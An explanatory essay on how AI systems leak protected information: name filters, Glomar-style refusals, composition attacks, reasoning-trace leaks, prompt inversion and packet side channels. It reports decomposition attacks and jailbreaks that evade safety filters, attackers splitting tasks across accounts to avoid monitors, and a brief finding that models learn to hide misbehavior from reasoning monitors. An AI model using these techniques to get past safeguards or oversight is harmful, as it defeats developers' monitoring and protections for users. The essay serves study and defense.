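In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that its replies broke off with an error message when they reached the name David Mayer. People tested other names and found more with the same effect. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a reprinted New York Times report, lists Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, both law professors; and David Faber, a television journalist. Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, adds Guido Scorza and notes that the names caused no problems in OpenAI's API. This suggested that the block was in the consumer app, not the model.

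Each test revealed whether one name was on the list, and the names together suggested why they were blocked. Hood had taken legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been arrested for bribery, and Turley had complained that it invented an accusation of sexual harassment against him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes a Reddit post that went through the likely reason for each name. The filter was presumably meant to keep ChatGPT from making false claims about these people, but it led strangers to look up the claims it had already made.

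People identified the blocked names more reliably than the reasons for the blocks. Zittrain seemed to fit the pattern because he had lectured on the right to be forgotten, a legal standard under which people can have search results about them removed. But he said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him and did not know why the block existed. Many people assumed the blocked David Mayer was a theater historian who had died in 2023 and whose name a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether there was a connection.

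An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company didn't comment on individual cases, and that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. But the company also said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection by mistake. It fixed that name, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several others were still blocked. Calling one block a mistake made it easier to suppose that the rest were intentional.

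Once people knew that the list existed, they could also exploit it. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database (2024), someone could stop ChatGPT from processing a web page by putting a forbidden name on it. In a more ordinary example from the same story, the list would hinder a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer.

### Neither confirm nor deny

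When refusing a request for records would reveal too much, the standard reply from government agencies is that they will neither confirm nor deny that the records exist. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, with exemptions for matters like national security and personal privacy. If someone asks for the FBI's file on a neighbor and the FBI answers that the file is exempt, it has revealed that the file exists.

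Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to retrieve a sunken submarine. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court considered whether the CIA could refuse to confirm or deny its ties to the ship. In guidance from 1986, the Department of Justice called the reply extraordinary and allowed it only when confirming or denying that records exist would reveal exempt information. *FOIA Update*, the department's newsletter, explained that the reply is for requests worded so that any other response would do harm, even withholding every record.

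The reply works only if the agency also gives it when it has nothing to hide. Suppose an agency has records on one in ten of the people it is asked about, and always gives the Glomar response for them. What the reply reveals then depends on how the agency treats everyone else:

| How often people with no records get the same reply | Chance that records exist, given the reply |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
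| One time in ten | 53% |
| Half the time | 18% |
| Always | 10% |

The requester learns nothing only in the last row. The FBI seems to aim for this. In a letter described in the court papers of *GREENSPAN VS USA* (2025), it said its response was standard for requests about other people and warned the requester not to conclude that records did or did not exist. The warning holds only if the FBI gives the same response whether or not records exist, which a requester can't check from one letter.

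Before agencies could give this reply about a law enforcement investigation, they once had to look at any records they held to check whether the government had already acknowledged the investigation or whether the public interest called for disclosure. In 1989 the Department of Justice announced that a Supreme Court decision required it to revise this procedure. An agency that replies without opening its files is like the simulatable auditor, because its decision can't reveal what the agency hasn't looked at.

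American law also provides an alternative for the most sensitive law enforcement records, called an exclusion. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, an agency applying an exclusion responds as if the records did not exist. The requester again sees the same reply whether or not the records exist, and requesters for whom there are no records get a useful answer instead of a refusal. But a requester who knows about exclusions can't fully trust any such answer. An output filter that quietly replaced a forbidden reply with an innocuous one would make the same tradeoff, and it would also mislead users who had no interest in the secret.

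For a language model, the developer would have to make a Glomar response consistent. If only operators with confidential instructions tell their assistants to say "I can't discuss my instructions," the reply reveals that such instructions exist. No single operator can fix this, because assistants without confidential instructions would have to give the same reply.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

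On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement, as Anthropic (2026) published it, doesn't name any weak algorithm. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. But they do say that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

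Each such assurance shortens the list of algorithms that might be weak, much as a wrong guess shortens the list of possible codes. The companies could hardly have left this one out, because the statement was partly meant to hurry people toward those standards. Omitting it would have protected the secret better but the public less, since people wouldn't have been told where to move.

The statement also confirmed that a US government announcement of December 2, which cryptographers had been studying for three days, had referred to the same discoveries. In that announcement and an accompanying advisory, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum methods immediately. The advisory told them to look for older algorithms not on its approved lists, including every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. (Elliptic curves and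 RSA are the two main families of older public-key cryptography, and the numbers in the curves' names are their sizes in bits.) For systems that couldn't move at once, the advisory accepted P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from these inclusions and omissions that the widely used 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a serious threat only if there had also been major progress in building quantum computers, and the government hadn't mentioned any. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin reasoned that because the NSA still accepted RSA, AI systems had probably made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem on which RSA is thought to depend.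 He allowed that somebody might instead have proved factoring to be hard.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, objected that the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory would have listed them with or without a new attack. If the list would have been the same either way, it is weak evidence about the curves. Changes from earlier guidance are better evidence. Valsorda noticed that the NSA now permitted hybrid methods, which combine a post-quantum algorithm with an elliptic curve, after previously discouraging them. He took this as a sign of haste, which supports the view that something serious had happened but doesn't identify the weak algorithm.

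Valsorda appears to have been right. On December 8, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the weakness was in a version of elliptic curve cryptography and could be exploited without a quantum computer. Hurst's objection is still reasonable, because Valsorda could have reached the correct conclusion from ambiguous evidence.

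Other people had misread the silence. On November 28, a week before the joint statement, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to suspect that the AI companies were not withholding breakthroughs in encryption. That same weekend, a link to an unpublished statement by a group of cryptographers set off rumors that an AI company had broken RSA. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the claim by Monday. The statement turned out to be about a theoretical result on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. Bellovin thought the result had little practical use without a quantum computer larger than the universe.

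Investors also had to guess, because the joint statement didn't mention whether elliptic curves were safe, and bitcoin relies on them to prove that an owner has authorized a payment. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes of the statement, then lost the whole gain by mid-afternoon.

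In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) asked how the NSA could be confident that a new attack wouldn't soon extend to larger curves. Wang suspected that the agency had known of the weakness since 2015, when it dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 from its approved list. On this theory, the NSA opposed hybrids because it knew that the elliptic curve half added little. It could have objected only to hybrids with the smaller curves, but Wang suggests it may have worried that singling them out would leak too much. That would be the logic of the Glomar response, a refusal made broader than necessary so that its scope reveals nothing. Wang has no direct evidence for the theory, and the NSA's stated reason was that hybrids are complicated and inefficient. Valsorda thinks the agency's sudden acceptance of hybrids makes the stated reason more credible, since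 the agency dropped its objection once speed mattered more than simplicity.

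## What permitted answers reveal together

Composition means combining several outputs to learn more than any one of them reveals. Each output is acceptable alone, so a filter that judges replies one at a time can't detect composition.

Suppose a company's assistant may give payroll totals for groups of ten or more people, but must never reveal one person's salary. A user asks for the total for the twelve designers and gets $912,000, then asks for the total for the designers at head office and gets $841,000. Everyone in the company knows that eleven of the designers work at head office and that the other one, Priya, works from home, so the user can subtract the second total from the first to find her salary, $71,000.

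Both replies followed the rule. A list of forbidden outputs wouldn't help, since either total is harmless to someone who doesn't have the other. The filter would need to account for what the user has already learned, which is why simulatable auditors use past answers. Even a complete record of one user's questions isn't enough if a colleague asked for the other total and passed it on.

### Rebuilding a database from inexact answers

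The company could change each total by a few percent so that subtracting one from the other would no longer give Priya's salary. But this protection fails if users can ask enough questions and the answers are still fairly accurate, as Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a database that holds one yes-or-no secret about each person. For example, a company has 100 employees, and the secret is whether each one has asked for a transfer. The user knows everyone's job, age and office, and may ask how many employees of any description have asked for a transfer. Each answer may be wrong by up to 5.

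Suppose the user asks about every possible group of employees, then looks for a list of 100 yeses and noes that fits every answer to within 5. The true list fits, so at least one such list exists. A list with "no" for 11 people who had asked for a transfer would imply a count of zero for that group. The true count is 11, so the database must have answered at least 6, and the user would reject the list. A list that fits can therefore contain at most 10 wrong noes and, by the same reasoning, at most 10 wrong yeses, so it is right about at least 80 of the 100 people.

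This method needs 2^100 questions, far more than anyone could ask. Dinur and Nissim's practical method needs a number of random questions roughly proportional to the number of people, and a computer can efficiently find a list that fits the answers. But it works only if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people. For a database of 10,000 people, the errors must be well below 100, or 1% of the people.

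Larger errors don't guarantee privacy either. An operator who answered every question from a random half of the records would produce errors of roughly that size but could still expose everyone in that half. Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." The US Census Bureau demonstrated a reconstruction in 2018, which led it to adopt stronger protection for the 2020 census.

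These theorems are about counts, so they don't apply directly to a language model's replies. They do show that making each answer imprecise isn't enough to protect a secret when an observer can ask many questions.

### The mosaic theory

In American secrecy law, the mosaic theory is the idea that harmless facts can add up to a sensitive one. David Pozen traced its history in a 2005 law journal article, whose abstract appears in freegovinfo.info's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*. According to Just Security, the government has used the theory to classify documents and refuse Freedom of Information Act requests, and has done so more often since September 11, 2001.

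In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) considers the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. That argument has no obvious limit, because an agency can claim that almost any document might reveal something sensitive when combined with other information, and the requester can't inspect that other information to check. Pozen argued that the theory is by nature especially prone to abuse, according to WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts*. Davis, a researcher on government secrecy, agreed in an interview with Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding material even when the risk is questionable.

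Courts have sometimes required more than a general claim. The FBI had a policy of withholding all the records it had created over 25 years while handling requests for investigative files, because those records could undermine its "No Records" replies. A federal court rejected the policy as inconsistent with the Act, and the FBI came back with a narrower one, according to the court's later opinion in *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2017). In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals found that the FBI had not adequately explained its handling of a request for records about its own use of the mosaic theory.

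A model's developer has the same difficulty. Almost any correct answer about chemistry could help someone with a bad purpose, so the possibility that someone will combine answers can't by itself justify a refusal. The developer has to estimate how much the answers help.

### An adversary who only needs to learn

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, as in most jailbreaks, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question, regardless of what the outputs look like, and can partly succeed. A model that never produces a forbidden output is secure against the first kind of adversary, but the second may still learn a great deal from it.

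To measure how much, Glukhov and colleagues compare the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before and after talking to the model, and weight the gain by the final probability. They call the result impermissible information leakage:

p(after) × log[p(after)/p(before)].

The weighting keeps the score low as long as the adversary still gives the correct answer a low probability.

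The same weighting can hide a gradual buildup. Suppose three replies in a row each multiply the probability by nine:

| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | Unweighted gain | Weighted leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.17 bits | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.009 | 0.081 | 3.17 bits | 0.26 |
| Third | 0.081 | 0.729 | 3.17 bits | 2.31 |
| All three together | 0.001 | 0.729 | 9.51 bits | 6.93 |

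The three separate scores add up to 2.60, but the whole conversation scores 6.93. An operator who scored each reply separately would dismiss the first one and underestimate the total. Glukhov and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing the adversary's beliefs before the first exchange with those after the last.

### The experiment with proxy questions

Their experiment used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They chose 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, classified as unsafe. A small model acted as the adversary and could question a larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, about six times for each problem. Llama Guard checked both the questions and the replies.

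The adversary used one of two strategies. One was a decomposition attack, in which it asked related questions that looked harmless and combined the answers. The other was an adapted version of PAIR, a standard jailbreak in which a model keeps revising a prompt until it works. The researchers then measured the change in the probability the small model gave to the correct option.

| Adversary | Subject | Leakage from combined answers | Leakage from jailbreak | p-value of the difference |
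|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Combining answers leaked more information than the jailbreak in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm, so the averages can be compared with one another but may not be in bits. Combining answers also set off the filters less often. With Mistral in chemistry, the filters flagged an average of 0.30 exchanges per attempt, compared with 2.07 for the jailbreak.

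The comparison somewhat favors composition. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the jailbreak had to both get past the filters and obtain a clear answer to a question the filters had already classified as unsafe, and these aims conflict. An adversary that only needed to learn some information could have accepted a less clear answer.

The final version of the paper, from 2025, extended the experiment to 744 questions, added cybersecurity, and tested four answering models with more filters. Glukhov and colleagues again found more leakage from combined answers, even after training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from the answering model. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

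### Newer models and harder questions

The choice of questions is a weakness of the experiment. The experts behind WMDP didn't consider its questions explicitly dangerous. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing. Across ten models, scores on the benchmark's biology questions also correlated only weakly with general ability in biology (a rank correlation of 0.11).

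Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidate questions and kept the ones that safety-trained models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and on which several strong models agreed about the answer. Fifty biology questions remained, and scores on them tracked ability in biology closely (a correlation of 0.94). A weak model then attempted the questions with help from a stronger one. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the seven stronger models they tested:

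| Model giving help | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Combined answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Composition mattered most for GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. For Claude and Gemini, a jailbreak worked at least as well as composition. The 1.3% figure makes the gain look larger than it is, because refusals count as wrong answers, while the weak model could score near chance by guessing. GPT-5 also refused about half of the partial questions, so its safeguards interfered with the attack.

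Partial refusals may provide less protection than they appear to. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same sets of innocent-looking questions, drawn from 600 harmful aims. Four language models then judged which model's combined answers were more useful. GPT-5.2 refused fewer than 2% of the questions outright and partly refused another 19%, yet its combined answers were still competitive with the other models'. DeepSeek's model refused 11% outright and did relatively poorly, probably because a complete refusal leaves nothing to combine. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models could give more useful answers. The language models used as judges sometimes disagreed, and no human expert checked whether the results would work.

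### How much composition helps an attacker

One partly valid objection is that somebody who knows which questions to ask, and how the answers fit together, must already understand most of the problem. Glukhov and colleagues found that their adversary often left out context that the larger model needed, and that some questions asked for a single fact and could not be broken into useful parts.

Being able to organize a task is different from being able to do it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on a set of difficult cybersecurity exercises. It solved none of them alone. When it could delegate pieces of the work to GPT-5.2 agents that weren't given the overall goal, it solved between 36.7% and 40%. The exercises required finding a solution that a program could check, which partly answers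 the complaint that multiple-choice scores don't measure real ability. But success in exercises is weak evidence of success in laboratory work, where an attacker also needs materials and practical skill.

The objection that much of this information is already public is harder to dismiss. Glukhov and colleagues compared what the adversary knew before and after talking to the model, but did not compare this with what the adversary could have learned from a search engine. Brown and colleagues (2025) tried to address this by removing questions that weak models could answer. But two of the strong models they used to establish the correct answers were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, which anyone can download. An attacker with enough computing power could have asked one of those models directly instead of using composition.

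The experiments show that composition can get past safeguards, but they don't establish that it gives attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. This gap in the evidence matters less for private secrets such as Priya's salary, which isn't on the web and can't be obtained from an open model. It would also matter less for dangerous information that only the most advanced models could provide.

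### Monitoring a user instead of a reply

If no single reply reveals the secret, a monitor has to consider several together. The easiest case is when they all belong to one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on transcripts of AI agents whose users had split a harmful task into steps. Good monitors scored about 0.95 on a measure called AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful transcript as more suspicious than a harmless one. (Guessing scores 0.5.)

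The monitors did much worse at warning at the right time. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts, the best monitor gave a timely warning in only half of the harmful transcripts, mostly because warnings came too early. Monitors often flagged conversations in which the agent then refused the harmful request. One language model wrote all the transcripts, so real conversations may give different results.

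A user can evade a monitor that reads only the current conversation by starting a new one. *The Violation State* (2026) describes about 30 conversations on one commercial system that each triggered a copyright block. The earlier conversations had no apparent effect on how each new one began. This is weak evidence that the company doesn't monitor across conversations, because it might review accounts over a longer period than the test covered.

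Providers could instead keep a history for each user. Brown and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama monitor the 30 most suspicious requests in a user's history, which raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Detection still became less reliable as the share of harmless requests in the history grew. *Magnet* (2026) argues that monitors should track what a user has become able to do, rather than look for harmful intent in each conversation. This approach resembles Glukhov and colleagues' measure, which depends only on what the adversary knows.

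A long history contains too much for a monitor to read every time, so the monitor has to find the relevant parts, which is difficult because related requests can look very different. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small model to find requests that served the same purpose and pass them to a second model to judge. With one earlier request, a Qwen3 model recognized 52% of the harmful cases, and with five it recognized 74%. About 9% of the cases it flagged were harmless. That proportion would be higher in ordinary use, where harmful projects are much rarer than in the test.

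Attackers can also spread a task over several accounts. In a real case that Brown and colleagues (2026) cite, attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked like defensive security checks. Anthropic detected the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this automatically. It groups similar requests from all users and, when a group becomes suspicious enough, has a language model examine the group as a whole. They tested it on simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. It caught 65.8% of the distributed attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that checked each conversation separately. Both monitors wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. The researchers say that their monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem, and that determined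 attackers can still disguise related tasks.

A false alarm rate of 1.47% means 1,470 wrongful refusals in 100,000 conversations, about thirty times the rate of Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers. A provider could reduce the harm by sending suspicious cases to human reviewers, but those reviewers would then read innocent customers' conversations. Liao and colleagues also warn that keeping and searching people's histories raises privacy and consent problems, and that a monitor could mistake an innocent user's unrelated questions for parts of a plot.

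Comparing requests across accounts can also create a leak, because a refusal may reveal what other customers have recently asked. This happened in Debenedetti and colleagues' image filter.

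## Channels that the filter does not read

In most of the experiments so far, the observer learned the secret from the text of replies or from a refusal to reply. An output filter can read that text, but a deployed model also produces reasoning, token probabilities and network traffic. A filter that checks only the final answer misses anything these reveal. The observer may be a user, a stranger reading published logs or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network, and the secret may belong to the user instead of the operator.

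### Private data in the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text, called a reasoning trace, in the same way as the answer. Some services show it to users, while others hide it or show a summary.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep personal data out of their reasoning traces. They wrote profiles of 20 invented people, with 26 details about each, and asked models whether an assistant should share a given detail in a given situation. A person's age, for example, matters for a doctor's appointment but not for a restaurant booking. The instructions told the models to use placeholders for personal data while reasoning. Eight open reasoning models used a placeholder in at most 5.4% of their traces, and between 19% and 78% of the traces contained real data. In a sample of 100 leaking traces,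 about three-quarters of the leaks were simple recall, such as writing down someone's age before deciding whether to reveal it.

Longer reasoning made the models' answers safer but put private data in more of their reasoning traces. When three models had to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy scores for their answers rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12. A test of the answers alone would have shown an improvement and missed the increase in the traces.

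Data in a hidden reasoning trace can still reach the user. In one study, models continued reasoning in the answer itself in 5.6% of replies on average. The study also used prompt injection to make models repeat their reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, this revealed at least one personal detail that a similar attack on the system prompt did not.

More recent models also leak protected data in their reasoning traces. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, put three people's records in a system prompt, along with a rule that the logged-in user could see only their own. In the four model families that could reason, protected data appeared in the trace but not the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies. Qwen3 8B leaked data in 55% of its answers without reasoning and 42% with it, but with reasoning, 65% of its replies leaked data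 in the trace, the answer or both. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference to the leaks that appeared only in the trace.

Reasoning can also make the answer more revealing. In a test by Otroshi Shahreza, a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't, because it looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse. If half of the people have such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that the person has one from 50% to 75%. The salary auditor's refusals also depended on the information it was supposed to withhold.

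An operator could filter the reasoning trace as well as the answer. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared several such filters, from fixed rules to language models acting as judges, and none worked best for every model. Green and colleagues replaced the personal data in a finished trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. The answers became 3 points more private on average, but the models shared 8 points less of the information they were supposed to share.

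Training can achieve more. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, trained models to follow instructions about how to reason, such as using bullet points or writing in the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the training examples concerned privacy. They trained separate LoRA adapters for the reasoning and the answer, and switched between them partway through each reply. On a test about guarding passwords, Qwen3 14B's privacy score rose from 41 to 93 out of 100. But its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 45% to 28%, and the smallest Qwen model leaked more passwords than before. Developers also have reason to be careful about training the reasoning, because they read it to detect misbehavior. Puerto and colleagues cite evidence that a model can learn to hide misbehavior if developers penalize what they find in its reasoning.

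Training may be unnecessary for some models. In *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) found that instructions worked well for the strongest models they tested, while weaker ones needed training. Otroshi Shahreza tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which may explain why instructions had so little effect in that study.

### Whether hiding the reasoning works

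Anthropic, Google and OpenAI no longer show customers their models' full reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it. Customers get the answer, often with a short summary of the reasoning. The summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini are typically about a quarter as long as the reasoning.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tried to rebuild the missing text. They collected questions, traces and answers from a weak open model, and had another model summarize the traces in GPT-5.4 mini's style. They then trained a third model to write a full trace from a question, a summary and an answer. They tested it on DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose real traces they could see. The rebuilt traces scored 53 out of 100 for word overlap with the real ones, or 49 without the summaries. But a model without this training scored 35 with the summaries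 and 38 without them, so any two attempts at the same problem would share much of this overlap.

The rebuilt traces were still useful for copying the model's abilities. A small Llama model trained on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's output solved 52% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 16% when it trained on the answers and summaries alone. This is a problem for a company trying to protect its methods, but it doesn't show that hidden personal data can be recovered, because a rebuilt trace only has to be plausible. *RECAST* (2026), which describes a similar method, calls the rebuilt trace a proxy for the real reasoning.

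The real traces were less well hidden than providers intended. Some services send the reasoning to the customer's computer in encrypted form and have the computer return it with the next request, so the provider doesn't have to store it. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found a way to read this encrypted text from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They could not compare the recovered text with the originals, but its length closely matched the token counts the providers reported.

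The observer could be a stranger, because developers often publish logs of their work with AI agents. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 passwords, keys and other credentials from 6,708 public sessions. Many of the personal details belonged to invented people in benchmark tests, but sessions with real users contained 62 keys for online services and 33 passwords. Of the 704 sensitive items from real users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. One recurring cause was that users asked the model to remove sensitive values from a session before they shared it. The model first listed the values in its hidden reasoning, so the published log still contained them even though it looked clean.

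The hidden text could also contain material that a filter would have blocked in the answer. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 advised carmakers on preventing theft, while its reasoning described the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

Panfilov and colleagues could not repeat the attack after telling the providers about it, although *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later found that one cloud service was still vulnerable. For a lasting fix, providers could keep the reasoning on their own servers or tie each encrypted block to one user and one conversation. Keeping the reasoning on their servers would take more storage and make the service more complicated. Users can protect themselves by deleting the encrypted blocks before they publish a log.

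### Rebuilding a prompt from probabilities and replies

A system prompt may contain confidential instructions or the work that makes one company's app better than another's. The prompt affects the probability of every token in the reply, and some services let customers see some of these probabilities.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* how much information a model's next-token probabilities expose about its prompt. When they replaced one word near the start of a text with a synonym, the probabilities still differed slightly many words later. Most of the difference was in tokens the model was unlikely to choose, so a reader of the text alone would rarely notice it. They then trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from one set of next-token probabilities. It recovered 27% of prompts to the open model Llama 2 exactly.

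Showing customers fewer probabilities gives less protection than one might expect. At each step, a model computes a list of numbers, h, whose length D is usually a few thousand. It gives each token i a score by multiplying these numbers by fixed weights wᵢ and adding the results, then converts the scores into probabilities. For any two tokens,

log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h.

Each ratio of probabilities therefore gives one equation for the D numbers in h, and about D suitable ratios determine them all. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 4,600 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 100,277 probabilities carry as much information as the full set. This compression made it practical to use the probabilities from many steps of a reply instead of one.

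A customer who sees only ordinary text can also reconstruct a prompt. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a model on many replies to normal questions and used it to rebuild prompts, including those of apps in OpenAI's GPT Store. Nazir and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama 2 Chat:

| What the observer sees | Prompts recovered exactly | Overlap with the real prompt (out of 100) |
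|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for one token | 23.4% | 75.8 |
| Text of replies | 21.1% | 79.5 |
| Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51.1% | 88.9 |

Text alone was almost as useful as one token's probabilities. Blocking access to probabilities would therefore remove the most accurate method here but leave another that works reasonably well.

These prompts resembled the ones used in training. Nazir and colleagues' exact recovery rate fell to 13% on a different collection of conversational requests, though it was 60% for requests to write code. The newer Llama 3 was also harder to attack, with 33% of prompts recovered. These methods look for a likely prompt, so a random password inside one should be much harder to recover than the instructions around it. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict text backward, using only text that the target model had generated, and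 recovered prompts more accurately than earlier methods did.

An app's user can also ask as many questions as they like under the same system prompt, which gives them an advantage over someone who sees a single reply to another person's prompt. Anthropic advises developers that no method of preventing prompt leaks is foolproof. It suggests screening outputs for telltale words and leaving details that the model doesn't need out of the prompt. Deep and colleagues' experiment showed that screening works against users who persuade a model to recite its prompt. However, the replies in a reconstruction attack need not contain any of the prompt's words. Leaving out unneeded details works against both recitation and reconstruction.

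### The size and timing of packets

When a chatbot's reply appears a few words at a time, the service is sending it over the internet in small packets. Encryption hides the packets' contents but not their size, since each encrypted packet is as long as the original text plus a constant. If each packet holds one token, its size reveals the token's length. Roy Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that an eavesdropper could often reconstruct the reply from the sequence of lengths.

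In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an eavesdropper could learn the topic of a conversation even when a service sends several tokens together. The eavesdropper might be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. They had a language model write 100 questions about whether money laundering is legal, and put each one to 28 models up to 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering conversations using only packet sizes and timing, and tested them on wordings not used in training.

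Their score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are really about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 50%. Seventeen of the 28 models allowed scores above 97%. Some examples:

| Model and provider | Best score | Estimated tokens per packet |
|---|---|---|
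| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 100.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Turbo (Alibaba) | 99.0% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 84.0% | 17.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 83.5% | 55.3 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 71.2% | 2.2 |

Sending more tokens at a time seems to help, but it doesn't explain all the differences, as the results for Alibaba and Amazon show.

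Real surveillance is harder because few conversations concern any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, if about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms for 17 models. But they had too few ordinary conversations to establish this. For four of those models, the projected precision is 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations. One false alarm in about 2,340 ordinary conversations would produce that figure. Microsoft warns in its account of the research that the amount and variety of the data limit the projections. But the classifiers improved with more data, and a government could collect far more than two researchers did.

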